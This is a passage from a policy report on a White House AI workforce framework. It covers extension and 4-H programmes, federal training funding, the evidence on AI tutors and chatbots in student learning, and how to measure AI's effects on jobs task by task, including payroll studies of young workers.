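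### Land-grant universities and 4-H

The request about land-grant institutions goes beyond the AI Action Plan but has a precedent in Executive Order 14277, which directed the agriculture secretary to prioritise research and teaching on AI through these institutions' outreach services. Their history explains why the White House might choose them.

The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land, much of which the government had taken from Native nations, to fund colleges that taught farming and engineering. Many of these colleges refused to admit Black students. A second act, in 1890, required states either to admit students without regard to race or to provide a separate college for Black students. The 19 historically Black institutions now known as the 1890s include Tuskegee University. Congress added tribal colleges in 1994, and there are now more than 100 land-grant institutions.

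In 1914 Congress created the Cooperative Extension System to take land-grant universities' research to people who did not attend them. The federal government, states and counties share the cost. Extension agents advise farmers, families and businesses from offices in or near most of the country's roughly 3,000 counties. Extension also runs 4-H, which reaches about six million young people through clubs, camps and schools. 4-H grew out of early-twentieth-century corn and canning clubs. Organisers had found that children often tried new farming methods before their parents did, and that the parents sometimes followed.

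The White House asks for technical assistance, demonstration projects and AI youth programmes. A fictional tomato farm can show how these differ. The Bells run the farm in Marlow County with eight employees, and a leaf disease keeps damaging their crop. The maker of a phone app says it can identify diseases from photographs, and the Bells wonder whether to rely on it.

**Technical assistance** would be advice to the Bells themselves. An extension agent could visit the farm, photograph 40 sick plants with the app and send leaves from the same plants to the university's plant laboratory. If the app confuses two diseases that need different sprays, the agent can show the workers which results to double-check. She might also look at what the app's owner does with the farm's data.

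For a **demonstration project**, the university would test the app in public. Six farms might use it in half of their fields for a season and inspect the other half as usual, while the university records hours of work, spraying and crop losses. Other growers would then come to see the fields and the figures. Extension's founders used a similar approach. In 1903 Seaman Knapp, an Agriculture Department agent, persuaded Texas farmer Walter Porter to try new methods on part of his land, and local businesspeople promised to cover any loss. Porter made money, and the approach spread. An AI demonstration could also guarantee farmers against losses, since a small farm may not want to risk a harvest on new software.

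The **youth programme** could use the same disease as an example. Members of a 4-H club photograph leaves, label them with help from the laboratory and train a small model to tell healthy plants from sick ones. The model works well on the Bells' farm but badly on the next one, where the children took their photographs in the shade. This teaches them, without a lecture, why AI can fail outside the conditions it was trained on.

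Extension suits this work because many people already know their agent, who has nothing to sell them. But an agent who is an expert on soil may have little experience with AI, so most of the early money would have to go to training agents. According to Granted AI, a website about grant funding, NSF has already joined with the Agriculture Department, the Labor Department and the Small Business Administration in AI-Ready America, an initiative meant to set up an AI coordination hub in every state and territory. Congress could link extension offices to these hubs instead of building a separate AI team at each university.

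### The money behind the requests

Section VI adds AI to programmes that were already short of money, some of which the administration had tried to cut. The table gives approximate recent federal funding for the main channels.

| Channel | Federal money a year | Who it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| WIOA grants for adults, laid-off workers and young people | $2.9 billion | Fewer than 200,000 people received training in the 2024 programme year |
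| Registered apprenticeship | $285 million | 714,000 active apprentices, whose employers pay their wages |
| Adult education, mainly reading, maths and English | $729 million | About a million adults |
| Cooperative Extension, main formula grants to the 1862 institutions | $325 million | The general public, including some of 4-H's six million members |

In its 2026 budget proposal, the administration asked Congress to end the adult education programme and merge job-training programmes into one $3 billion grant called Make America Skilled Again, with 10% for apprenticeships. Congress rejected the merger and kept apprenticeship funding at $285 million. The administration also proposed cutting about $600 million from the Agriculture Department institute that funds extension programmes, although the White House said it would protect youth programmes such as 4-H.

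Cutting adult education would undermine the AI training the White House wants, because adults who cannot read well will struggle to check an AI summary of a contract. A merged grant might still have been easier to run, and supporters could argue that it would have let states move money to AI training more freely.

Funding for 2027 remained unsettled in the autumn. In September Congress passed a stopgap law that carries current education funding into early December (Lieberman, 2026, *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*). Senate Republicans later released their own proposal, which AASA, the school superintendents' association, described as partisan in *Senate Appropriations Committee Releases Partisan FY27 Proposal*. Superintendents have to plan their budgets without knowing what Congress will decide. A stopgap also makes it hard to start anything new,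 because agencies generally have to continue what they funded the year before.

The administration has moved the daily running of several education programmes to the Labor Department, beginning with adult education and career and technical education. There is a reasonable case for this, since one department could coordinate the maths class and job-training course that Dana might need. But the Education Department has lost roughly half its staff since the start of Trump's second term, and grant priorities work only if staff write them, read the applications and check the results. Sonderling argued at a hearing that the Labor Department was only giving administrative support and had not taken over policy (Miranda, 2026, *Labor nominee defends administration's strategy for shifting Education Department work*). Democrats doubted that the moves would improve results for students.

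The 1890 institutions have a much older funding problem. In 2023 the Biden administration's education and agriculture secretaries told 16 governors in letters that their states had underfunded these universities by more than $12 billion since 1987. The estimate compares state funding per student at each state's 1890 and 1862 institutions. The 1862 universities' more expensive research and medical programmes may explain some of the difference, but they don't fully excuse it, because universities need state money to build such programmes.

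The rules for extension and research grants can widen the gap between 1862 and 1890 land-grant universities. States are supposed to match the federal money dollar for dollar, but the Agriculture Department can waive up to half of the match for an 1890 university if the state will not pay. Suppose Congress gave an 1862 university and an 1890 university in the same state $1 million each for AI work under these rules. If the state matched the first grant in full and the second by half, the 1862 university would have $2 million and the 1890 university $1.5 million. The waiver protects the 1890 university's federal grant, but it also lets the state pay less. Congress could avoid this by giving the new money without a matching requirement, or by withholding the 1862 university's share from any state that does not match both grants equally.

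### Who would miss out

Workers who already have jobs are the most obvious group the system does little for. Dana, for example, could get little help from it until she lost her job. WIOA training reaches roughly one in 850 of the about 170 million people in the American labour force each year, and local boards can spend no more than 20% of their adult and laid-off worker funds on training people for their current employers.

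Employees of small firms have the fewest options. A large company can build its own AI course, but a plumbing business with four staff probably can't. It would also struggle to take on an apprentice, because sponsors need enough skilled workers to teach them. In the Framework, the White House also asks Congress to give small businesses grants, tax incentives and technical help to use AI. Unless Congress requires some of the money to be spent on training, businesses could spend it all on software.

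People without a computer or reliable internet may also be left out. The Labor Department advises providers to deal with these barriers before AI training begins, for example through public computer labs. But in May 2025 the administration cancelled grants under the Digital Equity Act's $2.75 billion programme, which would have paid for much of this help.

Colvin (2026) reports in *DOL final rule revamps antidiscrimination requirements for apprenticeships* that a Labor Department rule taking effect on 5 January 2027 ends affirmative action requirements for registered apprenticeship programmes. Under the old rules, most sponsors with five or more apprentices had to compare their intake with the local workforce and try to recruit more widely if women or minorities were underrepresented. Employers had complained about the paperwork, and a simpler system might persuade more of them to take part.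 But women are still a small minority of apprentices, and fewer sponsors may try to recruit them without these checks.

Almost none of these programmes cover someone who works in a small warehouse, isn't looking for a new job and has no plans to study. She can read the AI Literacy Framework online if she knows about it. Her best chance of free in-person help may be the extension office, where she doesn't have to enrol or prove she is eligible.

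## Does using AI in school help or harm learning?

"AI training" can mean lessons about AI, such as how a chatbot works and why it makes mistakes. It can also mean using an AI tutor to help teach maths or English, or letting students use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for their work. The White House did not specify which it wants. AI tutors have produced gains in several trials, especially alongside a teacher. Students who use general chatbots on their own often seem to learn less, and researchers have barely tested lessons about AI.

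Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, reviewed 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and found broadly positive results in 49, mixed or no effects in 16 and negative effects in 10. The share of positive results was almost the same among the 14 studies whose plans he could confirm were published in advance, so researchers probably aren't hiding many failures. But many trials test tools that researchers have customised or restricted, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when a teenager uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

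Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, nearly twice the median effect in education trials, which is about 0.10 SD.

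Averages for single subjects vary more. In November, *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a review of maths studies updated every two months, found an average gain of 0.52 SD across 37 studies. The 12 studies that randomised individual students averaged 0.35. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found an average of 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

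These averages deserve some caution. One of the most cited reviews reported large benefits from ChatGPT, but its journal retracted it in April 2026 because of errors. The averages also combine very different uses of AI. In the maths review, the gain was 0.68 SD when AI supplemented a teacher and only 0.09 SD when it replaced one, though just four studies tested replacement.

### When students use chatbots on their own

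The largest study of unsupervised use is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). It used 30 months of school records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China to compare students who started using AI with students who never did. Within about six months, the AI users' homework scores rose by 18% and their time on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%.

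Scores on entrance exams, which cover several years of work, fell more slowly. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) mistakenly presents the 24% as a fall in overall student performance. The average loss among all AI users was smaller, about 7% on each exam, because many had started using AI recently.

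Nobody randomly assigned these students to use AI, so something else may have caused part of the loss. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a child who might both struggle at school and turn to a chatbot after their parents leave home for work. Strömberg and his co-authors reply that students who did not use AI almost never had a 20% fall over six months.

The effect is large for the amount of study time saved. A 20% fall amounts to 1.4 SD, partly because averages across many subjects vary little between students, but even in maths alone the loss was 0.84 SD. Yet the students saved only about 5 to 6% of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that these students also used AI for other schoolwork and got less out of class because they had practised less. That may be right, but the size of the effect is still harder to believe than its direction.

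The details fit the explanation that students were letting AI do their homework. Those who used AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. After five months, 81% of AI users were finishing homework faster than the fastest students without AI. The AI users who still took as long as students without AI scored about the same in exams.

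American data suggest the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 31% in high school and 27% in college, relative to the graph problems. In separate college placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised, so they had probably not just become better at maths.

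On supervised questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25%, which would reduce an even chance to about 43%. The estimate is imprecise, and the researchers inferred AI use from timing. FutureEd, an education think tank, cautions that the study doesn't settle how much harm AI is doing.

However, chatbots don't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. Everyone then took a test without it. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although chance could more easily explain that smaller gap.

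Time probably explains much of the difference between the Middlebury and China results. The Middlebury students had a fixed session and nearly all used most of it, so those who saved time on writing could spend it reading. A teenager using a chatbot at home can instead stop working as soon as it finishes.

About 9% of the AI users at Middlebury had the chatbot do the work for them. Graders rated their essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. This group had only about seven students, so the result is suggestive at best.

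### Where the debate began

Much of the concern goes back to a trial in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two versions of GPT-4, one that answered questions like an ordinary chatbot and one that gave hints designed by teachers. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost. They practised with or without AI and then took a test without it. KQED reports these results, relative to students who had no AI:

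| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

The hints prevented the loss but produced no gain. Knowledge at Wharton adds that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, which makes the problem harder for them to correct.

A widely discussed 2025 MIT study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble recalling their own essays. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which they switched conditions. The study supports the claim that people remember less of what they did not write. But the lower brain activity isn't evidence of lasting damage,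 because people would be expected to show less of it when they do less of a task.

Both studies used models that are long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps a student who asks for an explanation. They also do homework more reliably, which makes it more tempting to hand the work over. Better models could therefore increase both the benefits and the harm.

### Whose effort does the work?

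Practice builds a skill when the learner has to recall an idea and use it. Suppose a student's homework is to solve 3x + 5 = 20. If she pastes the equation into a chatbot, she gets x = 5 and full marks without practising any algebra. An AI tutor that prompts her to work out what to subtract from both sides still leaves the algebra to her, and it can catch a mistake before she repeats it on the next ten problems.

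Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, getting learners to do more of the thinking raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One method was to require students to take notes. But in another of the experiments, students learned about as much from ordinary ChatGPT as from a restricted tutor, so restricting the tool does not always improve learning.

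Adults can lose practice in the same way, which matters for job programmes and apprenticeships. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 experiment in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. In another experiment, using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts. If so, people new to an occupation, including many trainees, may need the most protection from AI that does the work for them.

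### What AI tutors have achieved

Early trials of AI tutors gave encouraging results under favourable conditions. At Harvard, researchers randomly assigned 194 physics students to learn a topic from a specially designed AI tutor or in an active-learning class, and the students learned more with the tutor in less time. The students were highly motivated and used material that experts had prepared, so the result may not apply to a typical high school.

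In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, teachers guided secondary-school students through after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and the students gained 0.31 standard deviations. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so some of the gain may have come from extra time with a teacher. That may not matter to a school deciding whether to run such a programme, but it does matter to one that already has after-school classes and is deciding whether to add AI.

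Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by giving the same tutor to all 770 high-school students in a Python course in Taiwan. For one group, software chose each student's next problem using their code and their conversations with the tutor, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence. Personalised sequencing raised final exam scores by 0.15 SD, apparently by keeping students more engaged. The Hechinger Report notes that all of the students had volunteered. The trial also had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of personalised sequencing, not of having an AI tutor.

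The researchers say the gain could equal six to nine months of schooling. An American research organisation converted a different tutor's gain of 0.11 standard deviations into three months. These conversions vary so much that readers would do better to ignore them.

The other tutor, Goblins, is a maths website that about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use in 2025–26. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, though they may have been more motivated. More impressively, half of the students reached two problems a week, whereas only about 5% typically use educational software as much as its makers recommend. It may have helped that teachers chose the problems and that students could speak to the tutor in several languages.

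*Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children assigned to use the tutor alone never used it, even though their schools had set aside time for it. Having an adult encourage children increased average use by one to four minutes a week.

AI can also help human tutors. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* summarises a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to tutors during online lessons. Students mastered more of the material, especially those whose tutors were inexperienced or had low ratings. This seems promising for schools that can hire enough tutors but not enough experts.

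### The Maryland trial

The most worrying result for AI tutors came from a University of Maryland study in October 2026, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates, to teach with or without an AI assistant on the course website. Access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, and by 0.37 in comparisons between sections of the same course. Students with access also took part less in online quizzes, discussions and assignments.

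But only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and around 40% of those had just one session (Bartanen 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If the tool affected only its users, each would have had to lose about 1.9 SD to produce the overall fall of 0.29 SD. A loss that large would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, often after a single session.

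Bartanen is right to doubt that the AI tool caused such a loss. Access might have changed how instructors taught, or the result may be partly due to chance, since with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders could affect it. The trial is a good reason for universities to test an assistant before buying it for everyone, but it provides little evidence about students who regularly use a well-designed tutor.

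### Lasting effects, age and unequal gains

Only three of the 37 maths studies tested students again after a delay, so it is unclear whether gains from a good tutor fade, or grow as one skill supports the next. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from the Chinese entrance exams, where losses grew for two years. Newer users may be losing less. Five months after students began using AI, the loss in monthly exam scores was about 25% in early 2023 and 16% by June 2025, perhaps because teachers and students had adapted.

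Younger teenagers in China lost 24% on monthly exams, and older ones lost 17%. Teachers there said that older students did more supervised work. The ALEKS data seem to show the opposite pattern, with a large change in high school and none in fifth grade. Both findings can be true if ten-year-olds rarely use chatbots on their own but would be vulnerable if they did. Primary-school pupils had the largest gains from AI in the maths review, so age is not a reason to withhold AI tutors from young children when teachers manage the sessions.

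The effects on inequality are inconsistent. In China, the strongest third of students lost 24% and the weakest third lost 16%, so AI narrowed the gap by harming the strongest students more. In Taiwan, beginners and students from less elite schools appeared to gain more from personalised problems. In Maryland, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not attended college, but the doubts about the whole trial apply to this finding too.

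### Do lessons about AI work?

Supporters of AI literacy hope that students who understand chatbots will use them better. The review could not test this because none of the 37 maths studies measured how much students already knew about AI. Purdue University is making AI competency a graduation requirement, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026), but there is little evidence on what such a requirement will achieve.

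*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that about 75% of participating university students said AI had improved their grades on assignments, but only 61% said the same of exams. Students are poor judges of AI's effect on their grades. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

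Two of the experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed come closer to testing an AI lesson, because they gave students written guidance on using a chatbot. In one, later scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better on exams.

Ignorance may not be the main reason students let AI do their work. Over half of the Middlebury students whose answers the researchers analysed said that the effect of AI depends on how a student uses it, yet more than a third of the AI users had it do at least some of the work. Telling students not to let AI think for them may therefore change little when they are tired and an assignment is due. Teachers might do better to have students complete one task with AI and one without, then test them on both a week later so they can see any difference in their own scores.

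Teachers also need preparation, and the Maryland trial shows how little light preparation can achieve. Instructors received guides, videos and weekly emails about usage. The assistant gave direct answers by default, but instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. Making it the default would have taken almost no effort. In the Nigerian trial, by contrast, teachers led the sessions. Neither trial randomly varied how much training teachers received, so their results can't show how much good training helps.

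### What this means for adding AI to every programme

The best argument for the White House's request is that students use chatbots whether or not their teachers mention them. About 80% of the Chinese students had started using chatbots by mid-2025. Deming argues that schools do the most harm when they accept AI without guidance or ban it but can't enforce the ban, and the studies of unsupervised use support him. NCRC's *Mobility Monitor* criticises Section VI, citing early research on AI dependence.

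A programme could satisfy the request by buying everyone a chatbot account, which is easy but has the weakest evidence behind it. Adult education classes are especially at risk because they teach reading and maths, and students can use AI to do that homework for them. A short lesson on checking AI's work for mistakes would do little harm there, but letting a chatbot write the exercises could keep students from building those skills. A sensible course would have Dana, the bookkeeper in the earlier example, reconcile accounts by hand before she checks an AI version. An apprentice electrician could likewise diagnose a fault before seeing the AI's suggestion.

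Programmes also need to test people without AI, because homework is no longer a reliable measure of what they have learned. Deming describes a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on a supervised final. The final may have been harder, but a gap that large is cause for concern about any programme that awards certificates for take-home work.

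Congress could pay for these tests without dictating what anyone teaches. It could also fund AI training in a randomly chosen group of programmes first and compare their trainees with those in the other programmes a year later. That would delay the training for some people, but it would produce evidence on AI training for adults before every programme had to offer it.

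## What is AI doing to jobs, and how could the government measure it task by task?

Training programmes need to know which parts of people's jobs AI is changing before they can sensibly choose what to teach about it. Payroll data suggest that employers have hired fewer young people into office jobs that AI can partly do, although it is unclear how much of this decline AI has caused. Researchers have not found widespread job losses. Federal statistics cannot settle this because they mostly count jobs, while AI changes the tasks within them. The research the Framework requests on "task-level workforce realignment" would address that gap.

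### A job as a bundle of tasks

The Labor Department's O*NET database describes the tasks and skills in more than 900 occupations. A bookkeeper's tasks include recording transactions and checking figures. Researchers judge whether AI could do each task or speed it up, and an occupation's exposure is the weighted share of tasks for which they answer yes.

Many American studies use a measure that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It counts as half if the model would need extra software built around it to do that. The table applies this rule to Dana, the bookkeeper in the earlier examples, using invented hours for her old job.

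| Task | Hours a week | Exposure | Exposed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices and payments | 12 | Half | 6 |
| Matching the books to bank statements | 10 | Half | 5 |
| Drafting reminders and monthly reports | 9 | Full | 9 |
| Calling customers and settling disputes | 9 | None | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 20 |

Dana's job has an exposure of 20 out of 40 hours, or 50%. That does not mean half of all bookkeepers will lose their jobs, or even that AI would save Dana 20 hours, since somebody has to check its work. The tasks also depend on each other. If Dana noticed which customers were in trouble while she entered their invoices, giving the invoices to AI could make her phone calls harder.

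Realignment is the later shift in how a worker's hours are divided among tasks. A year later, Dana's successor might spend four hours on invoices, eight hours checking the AI's entries and the rest mostly with customers. The number of bookkeepers would be the same, but a data entry course would prepare people for very little of the job.

O*NET can't track this well. It doesn't record hours, so researchers have to weight tasks more roughly, such as by giving core tasks more weight. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) reports that O*NET averages only 71 observations per occupation, is updated infrequently, and includes some data from as far back as 2006. Beech, who worked on technology policy at the Labor Department under President Biden, wrote the brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research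 organisation.

### The official exposure ranking

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five existing sources to rate occupations as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure to AI. According to TechInformed, three sources compare what AI can do with the tasks or abilities an occupation requires, and two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The very high category contains 206 occupations.

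Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) explains that the ranking's categories only compare occupations with one another and do not estimate how many workers AI will replace. The categories also do not distinguish AI that does a task from AI that helps a person do it. The three theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than in mid-2023, so they leave out more than three years of rapid progress. The ranking can therefore reasonably help researchers decide which occupations to study first, but it is a poor predictor of what they will find.

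Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure to AI, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5% by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. It expects the number of data scientists to rise by 35%, partly because of demand for AI. Some of the steepest projected declines also have older causes. Switchboard operators, for example, are losing work to automated phone systems.

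These projections may underestimate AI's effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS assumes technology and productivity will advance much as they have in the past, and generally departs from this only where it has convincing evidence. This assumption has usually worked well, because employers take years to reorganise around a new technology. But if AI spreads faster than earlier technologies did, the projections will reflect the change only after it has begun.

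### When faster work means fewer jobs

Employment in two occupations exposed to AI can move in opposite directions partly because customers respond differently to lower prices. If AI saved 12 of the 40 hours it takes to keep a client's books, the labour needed per client would fall by 30%. In this example, bookkeeping firms pass on the whole saving, and the price also falls by 30%.

Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If *e* is constant, multiplying the price by 0.7 multiplies the amount of bookkeeping that customers buy by 0.7^(−e). Employment changes by the labour needed per client times the amount customers buy:

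0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e)

| *e* | Bookkeeping that customers buy | Bookkeepers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 20% | Down 16% |
| 1 | Up 43% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 71% | Up 20% |

A business needs only one set of accounts, so *e* may be low for bookkeeping. It could be higher for software, because cheaper software makes many new projects worth paying for.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that bookkeepers do all the extra work, that their pay and hours stay the same, and that labour is the firm's only cost. If labour is instead half the cost, a 30% saving in labour cuts the price by only 15%, and employment falls by 11% even when *e* is 1.5. If firms keep the whole saving as profit, employment falls by 30% whatever *e* is.

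The formula also treats all bookkeepers as interchangeable. A firm might keep its experienced staff to deal with clients and stop hiring juniors to enter invoices, and payroll data show roughly this pattern.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

ADP, a payroll company, processes pay for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that appeared in ADP's data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

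Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15%. (Earlier versions of the study emphasised estimates of 13% and 16%, which came from a different method, so comparing those with 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.)

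Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so the researchers found no sign of widespread displacement. The gap among young workers came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs, relative to others their age. Base pay barely diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

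The 19% figure compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it is not the share who lost their jobs to AI. If 1,000 young people worked in each group, and a new generation of graduates chose differently so that the numbers became 900 and 1,100, the study's method would give a gap of 18% even though total employment had not changed. Such a shift may explain part of the result, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. The young people who ended up in less exposed jobs may still be worse off if those jobs pay less or offer little chance of advancement.

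The study comes closest to task-level evidence when it uses Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic classifies requests by task, and by whether the user hands over the work or uses Claude to help with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly handed over the work. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, and the link was weaker for older workers. Occupations where people mostly used Claude as a helper had no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in them.

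This fits the theory that AI replaces work in some jobs and complements it in others. But the usage data cover one company's product, whose users may not resemble the workforce, and Claude itself did the classifying.

### Did AI cause the gap?

The main objection concerns timing. *The Trouble with Timing* (Iscenko and Millet, 2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that almost half of the decline in the original study had happened by June 2023. Few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within seven months of its release. But interest rates had been rising since March 2022, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Iscenko and Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

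Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment generally but do not explain why young people in exposed occupations did worse than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August update, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, which was 18 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after interest rates peaked and began to fall.

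The timing objection is still convincing for early 2023, when AI probably explains little. It is much weaker for the widening since mid-2025, because by then employers had far better AI and more time to adopt it.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have struggled for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In a second sample, it fell to 6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

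But the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect. Language models are good at knowledge that people write down and teach in courses. If AI reduces demand for that knowledge, it will affect occupations with many graduates because those jobs rely on it. The adjusted estimate may therefore be too low, though the unadjusted one is likely too high.

Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones early in the pandemic, then lost that lead. The two groups were roughly back to their 2018–19 positions by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a return to normal does not explain the fall of about 17 points since then.

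The gap is much smaller in a representative federal survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the group most exposed to AI fell behind that of the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The true figure in the survey could plausibly be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differed mainly in education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did well in the federal data. Changes in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration may explain part of the difference.

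Studies using other data also have mixed results. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that researchers in the United States and Britain have found similar falls in hiring of young exposed workers. A 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker used government records and found reduced entry into early-career jobs. In California, a study of unemployment claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and fewer junior hires. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of chatbot use with official pay records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

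The most likely explanation is that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some office work by less than 19%, and that other causes have also contributed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their data cannot establish how much of the decline AI caused.

### Unemployment and the layoffs that companies blame on AI

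Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That fall is well within the survey's margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs in either direction. These figures rule out mass unemployment from AI so far. They are much less useful for judging entry-level hiring, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed.

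Industry figures give slightly more detail. The information sector, which includes software publishing, film and telecommunications, lost 23,000 jobs in August, nearly three times its average monthly loss of 8,000 over the previous year, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). The losses could reflect AI, earlier overhiring or weak demand for films, and the figures alone cannot distinguish between them.

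Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while employers across the economy normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction employs 319,000 more people than it would if the earlier trend had continued. These extra jobs outnumber the layoffs, but they mostly go to different people in different places, and much of the building work will end when the data centres are finished.

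The reasons companies give for layoffs can make AI's effect on jobs look larger than it is. A chief executive who hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI chips before AI can do any of the staff's work.

They can also make the effect look too small. If a call centre with 100 staff loses 30 people a year and uses AI instead of replacing them, it cuts 30 jobs in a year without laying anyone off. The payroll study found that reduced hiring was the main cause of the gap for young workers, so a count of layoffs would miss most of that gap. It would also miss indirect losses. A translation agency whose clients have switched to AI would probably blame weak demand when it lets translators go. Other companies may not mention AI because they want to avoid bad publicity.

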